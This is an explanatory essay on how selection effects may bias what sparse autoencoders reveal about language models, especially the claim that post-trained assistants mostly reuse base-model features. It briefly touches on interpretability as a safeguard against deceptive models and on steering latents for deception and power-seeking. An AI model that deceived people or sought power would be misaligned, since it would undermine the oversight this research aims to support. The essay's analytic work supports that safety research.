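# Selection effects in what sparse dictionary methods reveal about language models

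## How sparse dictionaries find features, and what biased ascertainment is

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its inner workings come from training rather than design, so interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside the network represent. One of their main tools since 2023 is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that breaks the model's internal activity into a large dictionary of units, in the hope that a person can name each one.

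Sparse dictionaries find only part of what a model represents. The features a dictionary happens to find are enough for someone who wants a few examples of what goes on inside a model, but someone who wants to know what share of an assistant's features date from its early training also needs to know how the found features differ from the missed ones. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem, because the patients who reach a hospital are not a representative sample of the people who are ill.

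Researchers initially hoped that sparse dictionaries would give a complete list of a model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the "ambitious dream" of enumerative safety, in which such a list would guarantee that the model will not behave dangerously, for instance by deceiving people. An incomplete list gives no such guarantee, and if it is more likely to miss some kinds of feature than others, it can also mislead readers about how common each kind is.

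### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. If the list had two numbers, we could plot it as a point on a sheet of paper. In large models it has thousands, so each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

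Most work with SAEs assumes that meaning lies along directions in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the older example of word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Under this view, called the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is the sum of the directions for the properties present in the text, each scaled by the property's strength. A feature is a direction that the model itself uses to represent something.

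A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. It stored extra features in overlapping directions when each feature was rarely active.

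*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, represent three features. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. If all three features are active with equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active together. Features in text are sparse in this way; for example, hardly any sentence mentions both the Byzantine Empire and meningitis.

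This makes a model hard to interpret. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and nobody knows in advance how many features there are or which directions they lie along.

Features also differ in when the model acquired them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and the result is called a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. A feature of the post-trained model is reused if the base model already had it and new if the base model lacked it, though "lacked" can mean several things.

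### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each unit of the dictionary: a weighted sum of the entries of x, plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. These units are latents, and for any given token nearly all of them come out at zero. The decoder gives each latent a direction of its own and rebuilds the activation as

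x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

where zᵢ is the strength of latent i, dᵢ is its direction (of length one) and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together, over a great many activations, to make this loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on the sum of the latent strengths, and λ sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to the error.

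Neither term in the loss refers to the model's own features, and an invented example shows why that matters. Suppose an activation has two entries, x = (2.0, 0.9), the constant b is zero, and the dictionary has four latents with these directions: "tourism" (1, 0), "bridges" (0, 1), "Golden Gate Bridge" (0.6, 0.8) and "tax law" (−0.8, 0.6). The encoder outputs 1.4 for tourism, 1.0 for Golden Gate Bridge and zero for the other two. The decoder adds 1.4 × (1, 0) to 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (2.0, 0.8). This differs from x by 0.1 in the second entry, so the squared error is 0.01. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.24, so the loss is 0.25.

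Combining 2.0 of tourism with 0.9 of bridges rebuilds the same activation exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.29. The description that includes the Golden Gate Bridge has a lower loss, and this would be true even if the model itself used only the directions for tourism and bridges.

Most later designs enforce sparsity differently. The penalty pushes every strength towards zero, including those that should be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each token, a rule called TopK. With k = 2, the exact rebuilding in the example would score best. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) sets the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. Of the other variants that Shi and colleagues review, JumpReLU learns a separate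 threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, so the general latents have to reconstruct activations without the specialised ones.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute, so the reconstruction error evidently contains a good deal that the model uses.

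Many papers call latents "features", which conflates what a dictionary learns with what researchers are looking for. A latent may match one feature, several or none, so a dictionary of 34 million latents is not evidence of 34 million features.

### Labels and steering

People can't feasibly label millions of latents by hand, so a language model writes the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran dictionaries over 10 million tokens of general text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave a second model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and prompted it to write a short description. A scorer model then used the description to identify which of a set of other snippets activate the latent, and its accuracy at this task is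 the detection score. Guessing would give a score of 0.5 in their tests, which used equal numbers of active and inactive snippets.

Typical scores are respectable but well short of perfect. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median of 0.75. Part of the shortfall comes from the choice of examples. A label written from the snippets that activate a latent most strongly is concise and usually right about those snippets, but Paulo and colleagues found that it misses many of the weaker activations. Labels written from snippets across the whole range of strengths are broader, sometimes too broad to be useful. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, note that the field has not agreed on how to choose the snippets.

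High scores are also weaker evidence than they look. Shi and colleagues cite a control experiment on dictionaries in which some weights stayed frozen at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. In an older test, human readers found a pattern in the top examples for 80% of a model's real coordinates and 82% of random directions. A latent with a convincing label may therefore match no feature.

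Researchers can also test a latent's label by steering, which means adding the latent's direction to the model's activations, or removing it, and observing how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Steering gives better evidence that the model uses the direction than observing when the latent is active, but the famous cases make it look more effective than it is. In a benchmark that Shi and colleagues describe, steering with SAE latents scored 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

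Some latents can be explained only by their effects on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that causes the model to write words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. Its detection score was 0.6. A pipeline based only on inputs would probably have dismissed it.

### Biased ascertainment

Ascertainment is the process by which cases enter a count. It is biased when some kinds of case are more likely to enter than others. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Arruda, Chervet and colleagues, 2026) describes the general condition as one in which the probability that an observation enters the dataset depends on something related to the quantity being estimated.

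A hypothetical disease infects 10,000 people, 1,000 severely and 9,000 mildly. One hundred of the severe patients die and nobody else does, so the true risk of death is 1%. Four in five severe cases reach a hospital, but only one in twenty mild cases does. The hospital records therefore contain 800 severe cases and 450 mild ones. If dying patients reach a hospital as often as other severe patients, the records also contain 80 deaths. In the records, 64% of cases are severe and 6.4% of patients die, while the true figures for all infections are 10% and 1%.

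These percentages are wrong because a severe case is 16 times as likely as a mild one to reach hospital. The odds that a case is severe are therefore 1 to 9 among all infections but 16 to 9 in the records. The records hold only an eighth of all infections, but both percentages would have been right if they held an eighth of the mild cases and an eighth of the severe ones. Adding hospitals with the same ratio would add records without correcting the percentages.

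*Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) lists several outbreaks in which analysts suspected this effect, including pandemic influenza and Ebola. The effect can be milder outside epidemics but still large. The 2023 meta-analysis *Prevalence and related factors of epilepsy in children and adolescents* put the rate of epilepsy among young people with cerebral palsy at 46.4% in studies that drew patients from clinics and 31.6% in studies of whole populations.

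Every correction that Lipsitch and colleagues reviewed needs a second source of data on how reported cases compare with all cases. *Communicating the Risk of Death from Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* describes one such source from early in the pandemic, a group of 565 Japanese residents flown home from Wuhan, whom physicians interviewed on arrival whether or not they felt ill. Contact tracing is another source. *Using secondary cases to characterize the severity* found that patients who had sought care were generally more severely ill than the people whom tracers then found through them.

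Corrections for biased ascertainment also go out of date. In *Estimating infection fatality risk and ascertainment bias of COVID-19 in Osaka, Japan*, estimated infections among people aged 60 and over peaked at 13.5 times the confirmed cases in the second wave, but the gap was far smaller in the next two waves. The problem is harder in interpretability, because nobody has a list of a large model's true features to check a dictionary against.

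### Sensitivity and specificity

A count can also be wrong because a test misclassifies cases that have already been found. In medicine, a test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. The same measures apply to any procedure that sorts features into new and reused, such as one that relies on a crosscoder (a dictionary trained on two models at once). Sensitivity is then the share of truly new features that the procedure classifies as new, and specificity is the share of truly reused features that it classifies as reused.

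The figures below are illustrative, for 1,000 features that a dictionary has found.

| Test result | Truly new | Truly reused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Reused | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity here is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and specificity is 810 out of 900, or 90%. Even at these rates, more than half of the features that the test labels new are in fact reused. The estimated reuse share, which is the fraction of features that are reused, is 83%, while the true share is 90%. Other values could make the estimate too high instead. The table also omits any features that the dictionary missed, however good the test is.

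### From a feature to a published finding

A feature has to pass four stages before anyone reads about it, and each stage can favor some kinds of features over others. Small advantages compound, so if features of one kind were 1.5 times as likely as those of another to pass each stage, they would be about five times as likely to be published.

1. The feature is active in the sampled text. An SAE learns only from the activations that researchers feed it. Templeton and colleagues studied the post-trained Claude 3 Sonnet, but they fitted their dictionaries on text much like its pretraining data, so a feature that is active only when the model is answering a user had little chance to show up. The sample matters again at labelling. In one dictionary of 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% were never active in their 10 million tokens; on text closer to the dictionary's own training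 data, the figure was 1%.

2. The feature gets a latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Room was not the obstacle, at least on paper, since 65% of that dictionary's latents were dead, meaning never active over 10 million tokens.

3. The latent gets a usable label. A latent like the one for reputation may fail here, and so may one that tracks something over a long passage, because the labelling model sees 32 tokens at a time. A feature's chance of passing this stage and the previous one together is its detection probability.

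4. Someone chooses the latent for the report. Templeton and colleagues say openly that they picked their four opening examples, the Golden Gate Bridge among them, for having straightforward interpretations, and that the four do not represent the rest. Shi and colleagues describe the steering examples in the same work, which include latents for deception and power-seeking, as "selected successes".

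## The argument that reused features are over-counted

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Part of their evidence is that post-trained models appear to reuse most of the base model's features. They caution that reused features may be systematically easier to interpret than features learned from scratch in post-training. If so, current methods such as sparse dictionaries disproportionately find reused features, and this evidence supports their theory less than it appears to.

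They call this a form of the streetlight effect, after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. The caveat takes up one short paragraph of a long essay, and they don't estimate how large the effect might be. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Post-training creates some new features.
2. New features have a lower detection probability than reused ones.
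3. Researchers draw conclusions about the whole model from the features they have detected.
4. The observed reuse share is therefore higher than the true one.

"Over-counted" here means that reused features make up too large a share of the features that dictionaries find. The count of reused features is still too low, because dictionaries miss some of them as well as some features that are not reused.

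### How secure the premises are

Most people, including Marks and colleagues, accept that post-training creates some new features. Marks and colleagues list examples that earlier work found only in post-trained models, such as features for refusing a request, for responding to false information and for the tokens that mark the turns of a dialogue. These were rare, at under 1% in the setting that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

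There are reasons to expect post-training to create few new features. It consists almost entirely of dialogues between a user and an assistant, and a model can probably fit these more easily by adapting its existing abilities than by developing new ones. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted one set of forelimb bones to many purposes. The evidence they cite is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, but Donoway and colleagues (2025) trained small models on hard chess puzzles, and the models appeared to learn the skill from scratch. Marks and colleagues also expect post-trained models to resemble their base models less as developers scale up post-training.

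The claim that new features are harder to detect matters most and has the least support. Marks and colleagues make it about interpretability, which affects whether a latent gets a usable label, but a disadvantage at any other stage between feature and published finding would have the same effect. One common test of reuse puts new features at such a disadvantage. Researchers train a dictionary on the base model and check how well it reconstructs the post-trained model's activations. The dictionary never encountered the new features in training, so it has no reason to contain latents for them. New features can add to the reconstruction error, but researchers don't label that error.

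Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat drawing conclusions from whatever a method detects as a general hazard of the field. They want researchers to ask how much of an interpretation depends on the way they measured it before inferring anything about a mechanism. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a study of how language models represent emotion, shows how easily researchers can draw such conclusions. It uses probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property off a model's activations, and finds that they work as well on base models as on post-trained ones. The paper takes this as direct support for the view that post-training refines access to existing representations rather than building them from scratch.

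For emotion, that is reasonable evidence. But human emotions appear throughout the pretraining text, and a probe can find only a property that someone thought to look for. The result is therefore little evidence about features that post-training might have created for purposes without a familiar name. Hu and colleagues add that a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

### From detection probabilities to the reuse share

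Suppose a post-trained model has R reused features and N new ones, with average detection probabilities p and q. Researchers can then expect to detect pR reused features and qN new ones. Dividing one by the other gives

observed odds of reuse = pR / qN = (R / N) × (p / q)

The odds of reuse are the number of reused features for every new one, so the formula multiplies the true odds by the ratio of the two detection probabilities. It assumes that researchers sort every detected feature correctly into new or reused.

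Suppose a model has 500 reused and 500 new features, and researchers detect 60% of the reused ones (p = 0.6) and 10% of the new ones (q = 0.1). They find 300 reused features and 50 new ones. The true odds of reuse are 1, and multiplying them by p/q, which is 6, gives observed odds of 6. The observed reuse share is therefore 300 out of 350, or 86%, although the true share is 50%.

For a true share of 50% to look like 95%, the ratio would have to be 19, because the true odds are 1 and the observed odds would be 19. With p still at 0.6, researchers would have to miss about 97% of the new features. Reused features would need an advantage of only 2.1 at each of the four stages from feature to published finding to produce this ratio. The ratio needed is much smaller if most features really are reused, as these calculated values show.

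| True reuse share | Ratio needed to observe 95% | Ratio needed to observe 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 11 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 25 |
| 50% | 19 | 99 |
| 20% | 76 | 396 |

A high observed share is thus some evidence of a high true share, even if the bias is real. The strength of that evidence depends on the worst plausible value of q. No detection probability can exceed 1, so if researchers detect at least one new feature in ten, the ratio can't exceed 10. An observed share of 95% would then imply a true share of at least 66%, and an observed share of 99% would imply at least 91%. If they detect only one new feature in a hundred, the lower limit for an observed share of 95% drops to 16%.

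The same ratio can also cause a small error in the share of reused features but a large one in the share of new features. If the true reuse share is 90% and the ratio is 6, the observed reuse share is 98%, which is only eight percentage points too high. But the observed share of new features is under 2% when the true share is 10%, so an estimate of how much post-training adds would be too low by a factor of more than five.

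### Berkson's bias

Selection can distort what the detected features look like as well as how many there are of each kind. Berkson (1946) described this problem for hospital records in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. A patient with two diseases has two reasons to be in hospital, so people with both are more common there than outside. *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* summarises Berkson's argument that the prevalence of one disease among patients admitted for another is a biased guide to its prevalence in the population the hospital serves.

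A simplified case from the pandemic is closer to the situation with features. In *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) suppose that only two groups in Britain could get a test in early 2020: frontline health workers, regardless of symptoms, and members of the public ill enough to need a hospital. Among people who tested positive, health workers would then seem to have unusually mild disease and everyone else unusually severe disease, whatever the actual severity in the population.

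Reused features may be like the health workers, with researchers noticing them even when they have little effect on the model's behaviour. Researchers may notice a new feature without an obvious label only if steering with it changes the model's behaviour dramatically. Suppose that a fifth of the features of each kind have a strong effect on behaviour, and that the detection probabilities are as follows. The figures are invented, but the averages are still 0.6 for reused features and 0.1 for new ones.

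| Kind of feature | Number | Detection probability | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused, strong | 100 | 0.80 | 80 |
| Reused, weak | 400 | 0.55 | 220 |
| New, strong | 100 | 0.30 | 30 |
| New, weak | 400 | 0.05 | 20 |

In this example, post-training creates as many features as remain from pretraining, and the new features are no stronger on average. But 30 of the 50 new features detected (60%) are strong, compared with only 27% of the 300 reused ones. A researcher would therefore conclude that post-training creates few but strong features.

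This doesn't always happen. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, write the logarithm of the detection probability (in their terms, of the probability that a case enters the sample) as

log P(detected) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY

Here X could be 1 for a new feature and 0 for a reused one, and Y could be 1 for a strong feature and 0 for a weak one. The last term is an interaction, which measures whether strength raises the detection probability by a larger factor for new features than for reused ones. They prove that the observed odds ratio between X and Y equals the true one times e to the power δ₃. In the table, strength makes a new feature 6 times as likely to be detected and a reused one only 1.45 times, so selection multiplies the odds ratio by 6/1.45, or 4.1. If strength doubled the detection probability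 for both kinds, δ₃ would be zero. Both kinds would then look stronger than they are, with a third of the detected features strong instead of a fifth, but new features would look no stronger than reused ones.

Whether the comparison between new and reused features holds therefore depends on how features get noticed. It holds if a feature has to pass one filter that favours reuse and a separate one that favours strength, because the probabilities multiply. If either an easy label or a striking effect is enough, strength adds little to the chance of noticing reused features, which was already good, and a great deal to the chance of noticing new ones. Interpretability research probably selects features in both ways. The new features that Marks and colleagues list include several tied to conspicuous behaviours, such as refusal. One would expect this if weak new features went unnoticed, but also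 if post-training mostly created features for conspicuous behaviours.

The distortion can be large enough to reverse a finding. Griffith and colleagues discuss an app for tracking COVID-19 symptoms. Users who took a common type of blood pressure drug were twice as likely as other users to report the disease, but among users who had taken a test, the drug appeared mildly protective. They think the simplest explanation is that selection into the two groups differed.

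### Whether the ratio exceeds 1

If new features are as easy to detect as reused ones, the ratio is 1 and the observed share is right on average. This is quite possible, because post-training teaches a model to hold conversations in ordinary language, and a feature for declining a dangerous request is no harder to describe than one for a bridge. But these examples can't establish that the ratio is 1, because they come from the features that somebody managed to find and describe. A ratio modestly different from 1 would also change little. At a ratio of 1.5, for example, a true share of 90% would be observed as 93%.

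The ratio could also be below 1, because researchers deliberately search for what post-training changed. Minder and colleagues, for example, used crosscoders to look for latents specific to the chat model and ranked them by how specific they were. If this attention gave new features a detection probability of 0.6 and left reused ones at 0.2, researchers studying a model with 900 reused and 100 new features would find 180 reused and 60 new ones. The observed reuse share would be 75%, when the true share was 90%. New features would then be in the position of the health workers. Because researchers would examine even the weak ones, new features might look weaker relative to reused features than they are.

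The direction of the bias probably varies between studies. Hunting for particular features has little effect on a count of every latent in a dictionary but a large effect on a list of notable findings. The epidemiological literature also gives no reason to expect a constant direction. Lipsitch and colleagues constructed three hypothetical databases from the same 2,000 patients. The true odds ratio of death for hospitalised patients against the rest was 0.375, but the databases gave 0.06, 0.33 and 0.42, depending only on which patients entered them. They warn that researchers cannot work out the size of such a bias without knowing how cases entered the database, and they recommend recording the circumstances for each patient. A paper on features could similarly record whether researchers found each latent while scanning the whole dictionary or while looking for the cause of a particular behaviour.

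### Counting features or measuring their effect

Even an accurate count of features may be the wrong measure. Suppose that 990 of a model's features are reused and 10 are new, but that each new one has on average fifty times the effect on behaviour of a reused one. Then 99% of the features are reused, but the new ones account for about a third of the total effect, assuming effects simply add up. The claim that post-trained models inherit their concepts from pretraining is roughly about the count, while a claim about where an assistant's goals come from is about the effect.

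Counting features also assumes that they come in definite units. Hu and colleagues point out that a sparse dictionary is only one way to decompose a model's activity, and that independently trained dictionaries can differ in their individual features even when those features occupy the same wider subspaces.

Minder and colleagues measure the effect of chat-specific latents by adding their contribution to an activation from the base model and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then calculate the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those the chat model produces from its own activation. KL divergence is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more, so the more the added latents reduce it, the more of the difference between the two models they account for.

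Researchers can measure the full gap between the models before finding any features. If the latents close only part of that gap, researchers can see how much remains, whereas a count of features doesn't show how many were missed. Missed new features don't account for all of the remaining gap, because post-training can also make reused features more or less active.

Measuring effect only among the detected features, however, brings back the selection problem in a weaker form. In the example with 500 features of each kind, suppose a strong feature has ten times the effect of a weak one. Reused features then account for half of the total effect. Among the detected features they account for 76% of it, which is closer to the true share than the 86% obtained by counting, but still far too high.

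## What it means for a feature to be new after post-training

The formula for the observed reuse share assumes that every feature of a post-trained model is either reused or new, but researchers can disagree about which label fits a single behaviour. Marks and colleagues list refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request, among the features specific to post-trained models. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) attributes refusal to old features that become active in new situations. Both could be right, because "new" has at least five meanings.

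### Five senses of "new"

Suppose that a base model has one direction for dangerous topics and another for apologies, and that post-training teaches it to answer dangerous requests with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Several different changes could be behind this behaviour:

1. New direction: the post-trained model represents requests to decline along a direction that the base model did not use.
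2. New contexts: the apology direction, which used to be active in letters to customers, is now active after dangerous requests too.
3. New combination: the danger and apology directions are now active together, and later layers respond to the pair.
4. New effects: the danger direction is active on the same text as before, but later layers now turn it into a refusal.
5. New concept: nothing in the pretraining text was about declining requests, so the base model had no opportunity to learn the idea.

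A feature is a direction that the model uses, so strictly speaking only a new direction is a new feature. An old feature that becomes active in new contexts or has new effects has a new role. Whether a concept is new depends on the training data, and a new concept doesn't necessarily need a new direction. For example, a developer's made-up name for its assistant may be absent from the pretraining text, but the model could represent it with old directions for names and for AI.

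Combinations are harder to classify, because a sum of directions is itself a direction. Activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, have 2,304 dimensions, so any direction is exactly a weighted sum of 2,304 linearly independent old ones. Without a limit on how many old directions a combination can include, no direction would count as new, and nobody has a principled way to choose that limit.

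Most crosscoder comparisons, such as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, look for new directions. The evidence that post-training reuses existing directions comes mainly from a different kind of experiment, which can't easily distinguish a new direction from existing ones used in new contexts or in a new combination.

### Applying a base model's dictionary to a chat model

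Researchers say a base model's dictionary transfers if it reconstructs the chat model's activations well. When it does, the two models seem to share most of their directions. Marks and colleagues cite such transfer as evidence of reuse.

The early evidence comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. They replaced activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with dictionary reconstructions and measured the model's loss, which is lower when it predicts text better. The loss was 1.70 with the real activations, 1.78 with a dictionary trained on the chat model and 1.80 with one trained on the base model. By this measure the two dictionaries were almost equally good, but the base dictionary explained less of the variance in the activations themselves, 61% against 69%.

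Kissane and colleagues found similar results for a small Qwen model, but the dictionaries did not transfer for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual in fine-tuning. They also excluded exceptionally large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total, and ran most of their tests on web text rather than conversations. They presented the work as preliminary and left open how many features were new.

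A dictionary's failure to transfer to a fine-tuned model doesn't show that the model's features are new. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports that some latents may carry over even when the dictionary as a whole performs badly.

Galichin and colleagues ran a larger test on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents at three depths in each model, with 100 latents active per token. Switching from web text to conversations on the same base model raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3 points. The base dictionaries were about 9 points worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models. Galichin and colleagues summarise the loss as 7 to 9%.

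More than half of the loss from moving to chat therefore came from the change of text. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. The 9-point gap might be an underestimate, because they trained the chat dictionaries on a quarter as many tokens as the base ones.

Dictionaries might transfer simply because the two models' activations are nearly identical. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same text and kept only the tokens where the activations differed substantially, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) These were 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. They then calculated two quantities. The first is the explained ratio:

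explained ratio = ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

Here x̂_chat is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation. A ratio below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation is. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the dictionary captured some of what had changed.

The other quantity, the overlap of active latents, is the number active in both models divided by the number active in either. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active latents, they share about 18 at an overlap of 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active. This change, which they call feature drift, is newness of context.

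Drift probably happens, but these numbers don't show that it accounts for everything. If two activations of length 1 have a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 0.2. A dictionary that fails to reproduce a tenth of the chat activation's squared length would have an explained ratio of 0.5, and the missing tenth could include a new direction. Galichin and colleagues calculated both quantities on web text, where a feature that is active only in an assistant's replies has little chance to appear.

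Low overlap can also result from small changes in the activations. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on separate tasks. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After training on 2,000 examples of this task, activations at a late layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with those of the original model, but the cosine similarity between the two models' latent strengths had fallen to 0.557.

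Chopra interprets this as a real change in meaning that is hard to see in the activations. It could also be partly an artefact of the dictionary, because the squared difference between two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.96 is only 8% of their squared length, and many dictionaries have a larger reconstruction error than that. Four of the ten latents that the change most often switched on or off concerned computer code, although the task did not involve code. Chopra started from an instruction-tuned model, so the study is about further fine-tuning rather than the step from a base model to an assistant.

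The depth of the layer also matters. Chopra's latents changed much less at an early layer, where the cosine stayed at 0.874. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which studies a language model that generates text by diffusion, found that base dictionaries transferred to the instruction-tuned version everywhere except at the deepest layer. Galichin and colleagues tested only as far as about three quarters of the way through each model, so they may have missed the layers that post-training changes most.

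### Why good reconstruction cannot show that nothing is new

Explained variance is an average over tokens, so a rare feature barely affects it. Suppose a new feature is active on one token in a thousand, and its squared strength when active is 10% of the average variance. If the dictionary misses it completely, the unexplained variance rises by 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001, or a hundredth of a percentage point. The 2 to 3 points that Galichin and colleagues measured when they switched models could come from 200 to 300 such features, or equally well from old features that had changed in strength, with no new features at all.

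A dictionary can also reconstruct a direction that it doesn't contain. Suppose it has latents for two old directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and post-training creates a new direction, (0.8, 0.6). When the new feature is active with strength 5, the activation is (4, 3), which the dictionary reconstructs perfectly as 4 of one old direction and 3 of the other. A researcher would see two familiar latents active in an unfamiliar context and would probably conclude that the old features had drifted.

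In a real model the match would usually be imperfect. If the closest combination of old latents has a cosine of 0.9 with the new direction, the dictionary misses 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the feature's squared strength. The table shows roughly how many new features would together add two percentage points of unexplained variance. The figures are illustrative. They assume, as before, that each feature's squared strength is 10% of the average variance, and also that the errors from different features can be summed.

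| How often each feature is active | Features missed completely | Features approximated with a cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One token in 10 | 2 | 11 |
| One token in 100 | 20 | 105 |
| One token in 1,000 | 200 | 1,050 |
| One token in 100,000 | 20,000 | 105,000 |

The bottom row is plausible. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) simulated activations with the long tail of rare features found in practice. The rarest simulated features were active on about one token in 300,000.

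*Feature Drift* shares several authors with this second study, which gives strong reasons not to rely on reconstruction. The researchers knew all 3,200 true features in the simulation. Four dictionary designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, the TopK design that *Feature Drift* uses, recovered only 43%.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the frozen-weight control that Shi and colleagues cite. On Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary whose directions stayed fixed at random values explained 58% of the variance, one whose directions could move a little explained 79%, and a fully trained one explained 85%. A base model's dictionary could therefore reconstruct much of a chat model's activity even if the two models shared few directions.

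Comparing the base dictionary with one trained on the chat model only partly solves the problem. If both dictionaries miss the same rare feature, they get the same score.

Transfer can still reveal large changes. Even a few strong new features would have a visible effect if they were active on a tenth of all tokens, as the top row of the table shows. The failure on the first Gemma 2B also shows that a dictionary doesn't transfer automatically. Good transfer is therefore decent evidence that post-training doesn't replace the directions a model uses most, but weak evidence about rare features, and many features specific to an assistant's behaviour could be rare.

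### Refusal as a test case

Averages over all text can't show whether a feature is new after post-training, but looking closely at one behaviour can help. Refusal is a good candidate because researchers have studied it in both base and chat models. They usually find a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones.

The concept of refusal is not new to post-training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), by Kissane's group, gave three base models 100 harmful requests and counted replies with openings such as "I cannot". On average the base models refused 48% of the requests, while their chat versions refused 90%. Two of the base models might have learned this from ChatGPT transcripts in their pretraining data, but the third, LLaMA 1 7B, predates ChatGPT and still refused about half. One explanation, from the discussion under the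 post, is that phrases like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are extremely common online.

However, the LLaMA 1 base model's refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. In some experiments, the base model generated claims that it did not understand the request or could not fulfill it. People had written about declining requests before ChatGPT, but they had written much less often about an AI assistant that declines on principle. Whether the concept is old therefore depends on how narrowly one defines it.

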